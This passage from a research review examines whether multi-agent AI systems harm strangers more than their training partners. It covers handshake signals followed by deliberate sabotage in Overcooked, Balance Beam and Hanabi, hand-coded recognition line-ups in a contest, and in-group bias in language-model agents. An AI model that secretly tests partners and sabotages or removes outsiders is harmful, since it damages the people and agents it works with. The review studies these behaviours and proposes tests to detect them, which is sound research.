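Some training methods do put it there, as a side effect of a search for variety. An agent that has practised with many conventions should adapt better to people, so researchers look for ways to generate conventions that really differ. One way is to train a first pair by self-play and then train a new policy π to do well with itself and badly with the existing policy π*. The new policy maximises

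J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*),

where J is the expected return of a pair and α sets how much a low cross-play score counts.

This works as intended in Blind Bandits, a game Sarkar and colleagues designed. Two players each choose left or right several times, and neither sees the other's choices. The pair scores S if player 1 starts with left and player 2 ends with left. It scores G if player 1 starts with right, player 2 ends with right, and every other choice is left. Any other combination scores 0. With three choices each, players acting at random score S in a quarter of games and G in one game out of 64, so self-play usually settles on S.

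The researchers then trained a second pair with α set to 1. If the second pair also plays for S, it does as well with the first pair as with itself, so its objective is S − S = 0. If it plays for G, it earns G with itself and nothing with the first pair, so its objective is G. The second pair consistently settled on G. Players from the two pairs always score 0 together because their conventions clash. They cannot recognise each other, because they never see each other's moves.

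Players that can see each other have an easier way to score badly with outsiders. In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup on plates. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that starts with a "handshake", leaving a plate in a strange place. A partner from the same training picks it up, while anyone else carries on fetching onions. If the plate is still there a little later, the cook sabotages the game. The handshake barely lowers a matched pair's score, but it lowers the score with outsiders even if they cook exactly as the training partner does. The sabotage is deliberate only in the sense that the policy picks harmful actions only when the handshake has failed.

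Sarkar and colleagues measured this in Balance Beam, a game they built to bring out handshakes. Two players stand on a line of five places, and on each turn both must move one or two places at the same time. They gain a point if they land on the same place and lose a little if they don't. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The game lasts at most two turns, and players see the result of the first before making the second, so a player can test its partner on the first turn and sabotage it on the second. When a policy trained with the objective above played with the first pair's policy, at least one of them stepped off the line in 16% of games.

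### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues' remedy makes a failed handshake an unreliable sign of meeting an outsider. Until a randomly chosen moment in each mixed-play episode, the computer draws each player's action at random from either the new policy or the existing one, so the game often reaches situations that look like a meeting with an outsider. After that, the new policy controls both players and earns the normal reward. An agent that sabotages whenever the opening looks wrong therefore loses reward with its own partner. A weight β sets how much these episodes count.

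| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Score with own partner | Score with the first pair's policy | Games with the first pair's policy in which a player stepped off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

The best possible score is 2. With β at 0.5, the new policy reached that score with its own partner and never stepped off the line, but it scored only 0.2 with the first pair's policy. Most of the loss in cross-play therefore came from different conventions, and a smaller part came from sabotage. With β at 1, the new policy was less distinct from the first and played exactly like it in 24% of games.

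The first pair's policy is not strictly a stranger, because the new policy encountered it in training. Sarkar and colleagues also tested the new policy with two simple bots that were strangers, one that breaks ties by moving left and one by moving right. Without mixed-play, the new policy scored 1.128 with the left-moving bot and −0.656 with the right-moving one, which plays much like the first pair. It therefore did badly with a stranger that played like the first pair and fairly well with one that played differently.

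### Sabotage of every outsider in Hanabi

Training against one opponent can also lead an agent to sabotage strangers in general. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) studied the two-player version of the card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, give each other hints, and try to stack cards in order for up to 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of 0.

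Cui and colleagues trained agents mostly in self-play, but in a quarter of the games they paired each agent with a fixed opponent and flipped the sign of the reward. The resulting agents scored nearly 24 with themselves and about 0 with that opponent. To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent played a card that earlier hints had shown to be unplayable. Agents did this an average of 1.14 to 2.36 times per game with opponents from training, depending on the opponent, and 1.57 times with three other agents they had never met. An ordinary agent playing with itself does it about 0.06 times per game.

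This is probably because training rewarded the agents for scoring badly with every player that wasn't a copy of themselves. They learned to recognise their copies and had no need to learn what any other player was like. Because the players share a score, the agents also lowered their own scores, as training had rewarded them for doing.

Cui and colleagues' remedy also prevents the agent from using the game's history to identify its partner. At each step of training, their method picks either the agent itself or the opponent as the next partner and reinterprets the whole game so far as if that player had made the earlier moves. Agents trained this way made at most 0.10 known bad plays per game. They still scored poorly with the opponent, between 1.94 and 9.07 on average, but with other agents their scores fell gradually as those agents' styles of play diverged from their own. The method needs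 hidden cards to reinterpret, which is why Sarkar and colleagues developed mixed-play for games where all players see everything.

### Harm without recognition

Hiding the partner's identity does not always stop agents from sabotaging strangers. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, tested Sarkar and colleagues' full method, including mixed-play, in a small Overcooked kitchen. Its agents scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with agents from the other convention. When paired with the other convention's agents, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

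Lauffer and colleagues attribute the failure to the objective itself, using a game in which players X and Y each move once, at the same time, and share the score.

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose two players, X and Y, each move once. In one trained pair, X plays A and Y plays C. In another, X plays B and Y plays E. Each pair scores 1 together, and players from different pairs score 0. If the first pair's Y switches from C to D, its score with its own partner falls by 0.1, while its score with the other pair's X falls from 0 to −1. The training objective rewards low cross-play scores, so it favours this switch once cross-play has more than a tenth of the weight of self-play. The switch is sabotage, because D scores worse than C whatever X does. But Y plays D with everyone, and with only one move it cannot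 test its partner first. A policy that treats everyone alike can therefore harm outsiders ten times as much as partners, and hiding the players' identities cannot prevent it.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out D. They train each agent to earn as much as it can with a helper agent, which steers it towards a policy that scores badly with others. In the small kitchen, agents trained this way scored 240 both with their own partners and with agents from the other policy. The kitchen evidently did not force the policies to clash, so the objective caused nearly all of the earlier drop from 220 to 2. However, a small part of training paired these agents with each other, so they were not complete strangers.

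### The line-ups in Clean Up

Contest entrants had another reason to build agents that recognise each other, since the ranking counted only their own agents' returns. In one Clean Up match, the tested agents identify each other by lining up at set places on the map. They then get a bot to clean the river, which it does once somebody else starts, and switch to eating apples themselves.

The behaviour was almost certainly hand-designed, though the match description doesn't name the team. Two of the leading teams wrote such line-ups as explicit rules, and the teams that relied on learning describe nothing similar for this game. Agents from Marlshmallows, a team that wrote all its policies by hand, walk to the west wall and stand side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others only eat. A cleaner leaves to eat once it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has seen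 enough other players in the water.

The other team, monkey_king, has its agents form a line beside the river within 30 steps and count themselves. If there are two, one eats and the other cleans when apples run short. If there are four or more, one always cleans, one cleans when needed, and the rest eat. The line-up lets the team divide its own work as well as use the bots' work. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* doesn't treat the result as necessarily antisocial, since the bots can also eat the apples that their cleaning produces.

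In Territory: Rooms, where a tagged player never returns, some teams used recognition to decide whom to remove. Marlshmallows' agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls, and they assume that any neighbour who doesn't do the same is a bot. Two players who meet later must each fire that beam once. An agent that fires it more than eight times must be a bot, because there are only eight other players to greet. The agents then try to bring bots within range of the beam that removes players. A team called rookie used neural networks but added a hand-written signal, in which its agents first colour only the middle of the four walls around them. It reasoned that removing a player frees territory, while attacks between teammates badly hurt the team.

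These agents spare their own kind and attack outsiders, so they would show a harm gap due to disposition. However, their designers gave them that disposition, just as a flipped reward produced the sabotage in Hanabi. The agents can carry out such a policy, but this does not show that ordinary training leads to it.

### Without a reward for it

No published experiment appears to show agents learning, from ordinary rewards alone, to recognise members of their own training run and attack everyone else. Some results look similar. Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play Overcooked with several agents, and users complained that the one trained by plain self-play often blocked them and stood around the onions. That resembles the behaviour of the cooks at the plate dispenser, but this agent had no incentive to distinguish people from its training partners or to hurt them. It probably just met situations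 it had never practised.

Lauffer and colleagues searched for a partner that would do badly with a fixed self-play agent but still play sensibly with at least one partner. The agent scored 240 with itself and 4.6 with the partner they found. The agent plays as if both cooks will circle the kitchen clockwise, but the partner goes counterclockwise, and each waits for the other to move. A score near zero can therefore occur when both cooks are trying to get past each other, or when one is blocking the other on purpose.

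Agents can also use the same cue to help. In another game that Lauffer and colleagues tested, two players collect red or green coins and score when they compare coins of the same colour. When a policy that prefers red plays with one that prefers green, each first collects its usual colour. Once the mismatch is visible, they pick up matching coins and earn part of the reward.

Ordinary rewards can teach agents to tell co-players apart when training includes several kinds, as with Rachum and colleagues' numbered opponents. By the arithmetic above, agents that met both their own kind and easily exploited bots would benefit from learning the difference if they were trained to increase their group's return. The contest team MeltingTeam thought the best strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with its own agents and defect on the bots. It judged that the two were too hard to distinguish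 using images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate. Adding ready-made bots to training slowed the work without improving the score much, so the team left them out of its final entry.

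## Do agents favour their own group when membership is visible?

Contest teams that wanted their agents to recognise each other had to invent line-ups and signals. An experimenter can instead give every agent a visible label, such as a colour or a team name, and test whether agents treat insiders and outsiders differently when the label means nothing else.

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested this in people with his classic minimal-group experiments. He sorted participants into groups on arbitrary grounds and asked each one to divide rewards between two others, knowing only which group each belonged to. Participants tended to give more to members of their own group. Montrey and Shultz (2019) write in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* that people do this even when they know that the groups are arbitrary and that favouring their own brings no advantage.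 Dividing rewards is a mild test, but Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) note that people also often punish outsiders more harshly than members of their own group.

### One defector and a whole group

Montrey and Shultz looked for a way that learners with no preference for their own group could still come to favour it. They started from the finding that people have more trouble telling outsiders apart than insiders.

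Their simulation has 1,000 individuals, each with ten random neighbours and one of two random labels. Neighbours repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. For each neighbour, a learner estimates p, the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the learner does, and q, the chance that it cooperates when the learner defects:

p = (times both cooperated + 1) / (times the learner cooperated + 2)
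q = (times only the neighbour cooperated + 1) / (times the learner defected + 2)

The learner cooperates if 3p − 1 > 3q. With no experience, both estimates are 1/2, so the expected payoff is 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, and every learner starts by defecting. Each mutual defection lowers q. After five of them, q is 1/7, the expected payoff of defecting is only 0.43, and the learner switches to cooperation. Two neighbours have the same record of games with each other, so they tend to switch at about the same time, and each then finds the other cooperating. When learners kept a separate record for every neighbour, cooperation settled at about 84%, and labels made no difference.

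In the biased version, a learner still tracks insiders one by one but keeps a single p and a single q for the entire other group. About five of its neighbours are outsiders, so one game with each supplies the five defections it needs, and cooperation with outsiders starts sooner than with insiders. It soon collapses because neighbours in different groups no longer share a record. Each pools its games with a different set of outsiders, so one may offer cooperation while the other is still defecting. Under the formula, one refusal of a first offer lowers p from 1/2 to 1/3. The learner then expects no benefit from cooperating and goes back to defecting on every outsider it knows.

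Some of those outsiders had done nothing wrong. They see an unprovoked defection, lower their estimate of the learner's whole group, and defect on its other members, who respond in the same way. An insider's defection damages only one relationship. Insiders also interact for long enough that their cooperation can survive a defection. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, a single defection leaves p at 21/23, or 0.91, which is far above what the learner needs to keep cooperating.

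The individuals in the simulation could not have evolved a preference for their own group, because they don't reproduce, and the newcomers who occasionally replace them arrive with random labels and no memories. Montrey and Shultz call the result ingroup favoritism because insiders receive more cooperation than outsiders. But compared with learners that track everyone individually, the biased learners mainly treat outsiders worse. Although no learner dislikes anybody, the result is therefore closer to what this report earlier called out-group hostility.

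Raising the benefit of cooperation weakens the effect. When p is 1/3 and the benefit is 3, a learner never chooses to cooperate again, however low q falls, so only the 1% of actions that the simulation flips at random can restart cooperation. When the benefit is 6, the learner chooses to cooperate again once q drops below 1/6.

Having more groups also reduces favouritism. With 20 groups instead of two, few of a learner's neighbours share a label, so tracking a group is nearly the same as tracking an individual, and a breakdown spreads less far. Having fewer neighbours helps for the same reason, but only if there are many groups. With two groups, favouritism stayed high even when each individual had only three neighbours. An agent that sorted co-players into training partners and everyone else would be in the two-group case.

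### What reinforcement learners pick up from colour

Montrey and Shultz's learners use a fixed formula and read the labels directly. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* reports a related bias in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which receive only images and rewards. These agents started with no bias but developed one based on colour, because they came to associate the colours they met with reward. They lost the bias after enough good experiences with the other colour, though this took longer than acquiring it.

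This comes closer to the main question because the agents' bias grew out of familiarity, which is what separates training partners from strangers. However, the agents could tell a player's group by its colour, whereas an agent from another training run may look exactly like a training partner.

### Agents with built-in needs

*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) simulates agents that can attack each other. The simulation uses PSI theory, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's account of behaviour as an effort to keep needs in balance. Its agents need to avoid pain, to eat, to belong to a group (affiliation), to feel safe in a predictable world (certainty), and to feel capable (competence). Each need works like a tank that leaks a little at every step, and the agent chooses actions to refill it.

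Two groups start at opposite ends of a map and meet in the middle, where food appears. Agents can share food, heal each other, exchange information or attack. Each agent scores every agent it knows from −1 to 1, starting with a positive score for its own group and a negative one for the other. Attacking a friend lowers the affiliation level a lot, while attacking an enemy lowers it little or not at all. Agents also tell each other their scores for third parties, so a bad opinion can spread to agents that have never met its target.

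Volkmer and Alsabah report that agents helped their own group and were hostile to the other. Adding an out-group bias made them aggressive toward the other group and drew their own group closer. This fits Sumner's view, that loyalty and hatred grow together, better than Brewer's findings in East Africa. Some agents from opposing groups nevertheless became close friends.

The designers hard-coded the actions, the starting scores and the low penalty for attacking an enemy. Agents tend to attack outsiders under such rules because attacking an insider carries a higher penalty. The simulation shows how a disposition to attack outsiders might affect a population, but it doesn't show that agents would learn one.

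### From biased listeners to divided populations

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, also set the group bias by hand, but they vary how strong and how common it is. Their simulation has 100 agents with yes-or-no opinions on a list of issues. Each agent also keeps an estimate of how much it distrusts every other agent. At each step, one agent states its opinion on an issue and another listens. The listener's estimate of how likely it was to hear that statement is

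Z = A(1 − U) + (1 − A)U,

where A is the probability the listener gives to the statement being true and U is the probability that the speaker is unreliable. Z is low when the listener agrees with someone it distrusts or disagrees with someone it trusts. The listener then adjusts its opinion and its trust to make the statement less surprising, and the one it is less sure of changes more. Agreement therefore builds trust and disagreement erodes it, while a statement from a distrusted speaker pushes the listener's opinion the other way.

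Each agent also has one of two arbitrary labels. A biased listener adds an amount b to its measure of agreement when the speaker shares its label and subtracts b when the speaker doesn't. If b is 1 and the listener mildly agrees with an outsider, at 0.5, the bias lowers its agreement to −0.5. This changes the listener's estimate of the chance that the statement is true from 69% to 31%, so it trusts the outsider less after hearing something it agrees with.

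| Bias in the population | What the population settles into |
|---|---|
| Very weak or very rare | Two camps that distrust each other, unrelated to the labels |
| In favour of insiders, moderate and very common | Two camps that follow the labels in both trust and opinion |
| In favour of insiders, stronger but less common | Trust follows the labels, opinions mostly don't |
| In favour of outsiders, common | Agents distrust their own group and trust the other, with no consistent camps |

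When half the agents had a bias of 1, opinions barely followed labels, even in very long runs. The measure of how closely opinions followed labels was 0.033, and it was 0.034 after a million interactions per pair in each direction. When every agent had a bias of 0.5, it was 0.597.

The population with no bias may matter more for agents from separate training runs. It still split into two camps that distrusted each other. Chance differences at the start decided which camp each agent joined, much as chance decided which of Rachum and colleagues' agents became dominant. An observer who later noticed the distrust might mistake it for group hostility, even though the agents were responding only to agreement.

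Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model changes its opinions and trust as their rule predicts. The rule correctly predicted the direction of 94.7% of 550 measured changes in opinion and 86.0% of 712 changes in trust. This supports the rule for updating, but the group bias remains an assumption. The simulation's outcomes are patterns of trust and opinion, and its agents cannot take anything from one another.

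### Language models with arbitrary labels

Language models learn from human writing, so they may carry human group biases before they play any game. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are", and found preferences for the in-group and against out-groups similar to those of humans. This is evidence about what models write, and a model that writes such sentences could still treat everyone alike in a game.

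In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) tested whether agents favour their own group. Each simulation had 20 agents, half with the invented label Kappa and half with Tilon. On each of 500 turns, an agent faced another agent chosen at random and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, criticise it, or gossip to it about a third agent. Every action except the neutral response could change a trust score between 0 and 1, which started at 0.5 and appeared in the agents' prompts. Lee ran six models 20 times each under three conditions. The table shows agents' average trust in their own group minus their average trust in the other group.

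| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation rationed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

All six models favoured their own group when labels were visible, mainly by giving insiders more positive responses and outsiders more neutral ones. No model favoured either group when labels were hidden. Qwen3 showed the strongest bias. It complimented insiders about 15 percentage points more often than outsiders, cooperated with them about 16 points more often, and responded neutrally to them about 30 points less often.

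The hidden-label condition provides a neutral baseline, which is hard to construct for agents in games like Gathering. Lee reports that average trust for Falcon was 0.671 with hidden labels. With visible labels, it was 0.670 within groups and 0.624 between them, so almost the whole gap came from worse treatment of outsiders. The agents mostly responded neutrally to outsiders when they could have complimented them, and did nothing resembling an attack.

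The agents could have been more hostile, since criticism and gossip both lowered trust, but no model used either more often once group labels were visible. A constant total could hide a change in who gets criticised, as Lee describes for compliments, but the changes in targeting that Lee reports involve friendly and neutral actions.

In the third condition, an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in ten of its own turns, and this rationing didn't significantly increase any model's bias either. Scarcity made agents in Gathering more aggressive, but those agents could get more apples by removing a rival. Lee's agents gained nothing by hurting anyone, and the software turned any cooperation beyond the ration into a neutral response, so they had fewer chances to favor their own group.

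In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, the 64 agents did a task modelled on Tajfel's. An agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, and each column set the amounts that two targets would receive. In a simplified, made-up example, the columns might run from 13 and 1 through 7 and 7 to 1 and 13. When both targets belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns near the middle. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, they shifted toward the insider in all three kinds of table tested.

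The shift disappeared when the researchers told agents that the other group was entirely human. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* attributes this to a learned norm of treating people well, and reports that the bias can return when agents are unsure whether the others are human. If so, how a language model treats a stranger depends partly on what it has been told the stranger is.

### Following the group's example

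In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) argues from experiments on fifteen OpenAI models that a free choice between two recipients may exaggerate the effect of a group label. Chen repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made several separate decisions under slightly different conditions. Favoritism is the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider.

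When GPT-4.1 mini had no history to go on and could not keep points for itself, it favoured the insider by 6.2 points. When it could keep points, the figure fell to 1.8. Across the twelve models with a large label effect, the same change reduced the median from about 6 to about 2. When Chen deleted the sentence reminding the agent that it would receive nothing either way, the share of ten-to-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen suggests that having no stake in the split encourages a model to act out its group membership.

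Chen notes that every published minimal-group study of language models they could find used free choices. In one of these studies, a second 2026 paper by Lee, models divided rewards once among arbitrary groups. Caticha and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that arbitrary labels reproduce Tajfel's effect in language models.

Once giving had a cost, the ten rounds of play mattered more than the label. They added between about 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 models, and agents extended the favouritism to newcomers who had the same label but had never played. To find out what agents were learning from the rounds, Chen replaced the real rounds with invented ones. The table shows the results for six models. In the last column, each group favours itself, but the insider the agent could choose had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous.

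| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

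After an even-handed history, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. After a history in which the agent's own group favoured the other side, it was negative on every model. Chen reads this as agents conforming to what they have seen their group do, and finds no sign of a fixed preference for insiders.

Agents may favour insiders partly to repay them, because when each group favours itself, insiders are also the ones who have given the agent points. Chen partly tested this by showing agents only their own past gifts, which left no favours to repay. Even so, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured insiders by 4.5 to 8.2 points, perhaps to stay consistent with their past choices. GPT-6 Astra hardly reacted to its own gifts (0.2 points) but followed everyone else's (5.0 points), so repayment remains a possible explanation for that model.

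In real rounds, Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so it never saw a group favour itself. When given an invented history of favouritism, it showed favouritism too. This shows how much the opening moves can matter. As with a convention, a population may keep favouring insiders, or keep being fair, simply because it began that way. Claude Opus 5.5 was less easily influenced. It copied generosity toward the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism toward its own.

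The effect of history is less robust to prompt wording in smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect in GPT-4.1 mini (from 3.8 points to −0.1), while nine stronger models showed it under all four wordings that Chen tried.

### Blaming one member or all of them

In Montrey and Shultz's simulation, a single defection can ruin relations with a whole group. Most of the language models distinguished better between individuals. In the table's last column, the stronger models favoured the generous outsider, and only the four smallest OpenAI models favoured the stingy insider. Chen also wrote histories in which a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating. With 14 of 15 models, the cheat's share fell to zero, while the treatment of other members changed by less than a point.

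Some models (GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and o3) gave a cheater from their own group between 1 and 4.3 points more than an outsider who had cheated in the same way. This resembles the human tendency to punish outsiders more harshly, although the agents punished only by giving fewer points.

Repeated mistreatment did spread blame beyond the agents responsible. When two insiders targeted the agent for five rounds and the rest of its group went along, 12 of 15 models also gave less to uninvolved members. They kept eight or nine of the ten points and didn't give the difference to the other group. Abuse by the other group had no consistent effect on favoritism, raising it by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and lowering it by 2.0 on GPT-5.1.

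Chen also tested whether agents remembered groups or individuals, and found that they recognised particular players from the log. Favouritism persisted when Chen removed the group labels but kept the players' names. When Chen changed the names as well, it fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models.

### Believing similar peers

The persona experiments in *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are harder to explain by conformity, because the agents had no history with their peers. Each agent played an invented person with an age, occupation and interests. It answered a question and then heard from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. Lei and colleagues kept only cases where the agent's first answer was right and measured how often it switched to a peer's wrong answer.

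In the main test, where both peers were wrong, agents switched to the similar peer's answer more often than to the other's. The gap widened as the personas became less similar and fell close to zero when the researchers removed the persona descriptions. Similar peers who were wrong also did more damage than dissimilar ones, even when three dissimilar peers outnumbered them. The bias was strongest on the subjects where the model was least accurate (correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects). Telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced the bias more than two more elaborate prompts did.

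However, a persona isn't an arbitrary label. An agent playing a nurse might reasonably give extra weight to another nurse's answer on a medical question, though not on most of the other questions. Ignoring a peer's answer also doesn't harm the peer, and any harm is to the agent that gives up a correct answer.

### Labels and training runs

In Lee's and Chen's experiments, all the agents in a society ran on the same model, so Kappa and Tilon agents had identical training and differed only in the wording of their prompts. In a harm matrix with one row per training run, both groups would fall in the same diagonal cell, so these studies measure how agents treat copies of themselves that have different tags. Two Gathering agents from separate runs are the reverse case, with different training and no tag.

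If agents from different firms announced who made them, their tags would coincide with their training. Chen's results suggest that language models might then favour their firm's other agents, including ones they had never met, if they had watched those agents favour each other. The results give no reason to expect this if the behaviour they had watched was even-handed. Caticha and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer to showing a bias based on training. In that work, language models acting as judges preferred text they had written themselves to text by people or other models. A preference for a familiar style could produce that result without any sense of a group.

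It is just as uncertain whether agents that share less with outsiders will also attack them. An outsider who gets two points instead of eight still gains two, whereas a Gathering player hit by the beam loses time it would otherwise have had. Evidence on people from Brewer and from Romano and colleagues also suggests that favouring insiders with benefits is a poor guide to harming outsiders. Lee's agents could do damage but did so no more often when labels appeared. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents did attack outsiders, under rules that let them do so at little loss to themselves.

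## Which tests separate clashing conventions from hostility to strangers?

If a harm matrix shows that agents tag strangers more often than their training partners at equal opportunity, the agents may still not be reacting to strangers as outsiders. Besides clashing conventions and a disposition to treat outsiders worse, the gap has two possible explanations. The agent may be confused because the stranger creates situations the agent never practised. Or it may be opportunistic and attack anyone who is easy to hit and slow to shoot back, which could describe strangers better than a partner that learned to dodge it.

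| Test | Clashing conventions | Confusion | Opportunism | Disposition against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the partner's identity cue but not its behaviour | Harm stays the same | Harm stays the same, if the cue is familiar | Harm stays the same | Harm follows the cue |
| Let the pair adapt over many episodes | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap lasts while the stranger is an easy target | Gap lasts, or fades as the stranger becomes familiar |
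| Use a game with one workable convention | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Pair the agent with an inert partner | Little harm | Erratic harm | Little harm, unless the partner is in the way | Harm, if the agent takes it for an outsider |
| Compare the attacker's return with its beam on and off | Attacks on strangers usually cost it reward | No clear pattern | Attacks on strangers pay | Attacks continue even at a cost |

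No single test is enough, because at least two explanations lead to much the same result in every row.

### Changing only the identity cue

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) changed what agents knew about each other but kept the underlying models the same. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 language-model agents, from three to five model families, had to agree on a leader or on which members to remove. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and agents got no reward for siding with their own model family.

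The researchers hid the family names, showed the true ones, or shuffled them so that every agent had the wrong family name. They linked two agents whenever one adopted the vote the other had sent it, and used an algorithm to find communities in the resulting network. The table shows how well the communities matched each grouping in evenly divided groups of 12. A score near 0 means the match was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

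| Task | Names hidden, real families | True names | Shuffled names, visible label | Shuffled names, real families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a leader | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Remove members | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The communities followed the label and were almost unrelated to the real model. They still followed it when colours replaced the family names, so the reputations of the companies behind the models can't explain the result. This is evidence of factions but not of harm, because agents lost nothing when they were removed and the scores measure which voters agreed, not whether they voted against outsiders.

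The same design would work in reinforcement learning if each run's agents had a visible colour. The tested agent would meet both its training partner and a stranger in each colour. If its behaviour changed with its partner's colour while the partner's policy stayed the same, that would point to a disposition, whereas a change caused by the policy alone would point to one of the other explanations. An unfamiliar colour might also confuse the network, so the experimenter should put the new colour on a harmless object too. If the agent plays worse near the object, confusion is the more likely explanation.

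Where agents look alike, an experimenter could have the training partner play the opening of an episode and then switch control to the stranger's policy, or the reverse. At the switch, the computer would return both players to their starting places and regrow the apples, so that only the tested agent's memory of the opening differed. If the agent fired more at the same stranger after the stranger had played the opening than after its partner had, it would be responding to whom it seemed to have met. However, an agent that punishes departures from its convention could also fire more because of something that happened in the opening. Dropping the episodes with early shots removes only the most obvious provocations.

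Agents that can recognise their training partners may still defect on them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, learning agents spent half of their training episodes with another learner and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which they faced. Across ten seeds, the learners came to cooperate with each other in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. When they were told who their co-player was, they came to defect on each other instead. The proposed explanation is that agents without this information must learn to adapt quickly, which leaves them open to extortion, and when two such agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Agents told whom they face would have no need to learn this adaptation.

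### Letting the pair adapt

If a stranger's unfamiliar habits cause the harm, practice with that stranger should reduce it. *CooT* (2025) tests an agent that adapts to a partner using records of their earlier episodes together. The tests covered five Overcooked layouts, with 10 to 15 unfamiliar partners on each, over 50 episodes. The agent improved within the first 15 episodes and kept the gain, while the other methods barely adapted. The tests measured only the team's reward, in a game without attacks, and the improvement is equally consistent with early problems caused by clashing conventions or by confusion.

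Morri and colleagues count attacks by type of partner, which few studies do. Their game is a small two-player version of Cleanup, in which a zap affects the other player for five rounds. The table shows the number of zaps by agents using their method over all of training, averaged over five runs.

| Agent and partner | Attempted zaps | Successful zaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent with a copy of itself | 11,000 | 3,300 |
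| Cooperative agent with a standard PPO agent | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| Agent that can switch to a hostile policy, with a PPO agent | 60,000 | 12,000 |

The cooperative agent has no hostile policy to switch to, yet it attempted almost three times as many zaps at the PPO agent as at a copy of itself. Successful zaps rose less than attempts because its success rate fell from 30% to 19%. The five runs varied widely, with a spread of 18,000 around the average of 31,000.

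The PPO agent was not strictly a stranger, because the two learned together. Morri and colleagues report only total zaps, which don't show whether the zapping faded as the agents got used to each other or continued to the end. They also don't count the PPO agent's zaps, so the zapping they report may have been retaliation.

Agents may be hostile to strangers even if the gap in harm between strangers and training partners eventually closes. Their hostility could wear off with familiarity, and if both agents keep training, they may unlearn a habit of attacking strangers that lowers their reward. A gap that lasts could mean that the stranger never learned to defend itself, instead of hostility.

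### Conventions, inert partners and the price of attacking

Stastny and colleagues compared two Coin Games, one with a single way to cooperate and one with several. Adding the same tagging beam to both games would let the comparison test for attacks. If only the game with several ways to cooperate showed more tagging between strangers than between partners, clashing conventions would be the likely cause. If the gap were equally large in both games, conventions would explain little of it.

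An inert player in a corner takes no apples and threatens nobody, so an opportunist gains little by removing it. If a trained agent keeps shooting it anyway, the policy may be hostile to unfamiliar players or may fire a lot in general. The rate of firing when nobody is in range helps to tell the two apart. Extra harm to a player that moves at random is harder to interpret, because the agent may be exploiting an easy target or may be confused by a player unlike any it trained with.

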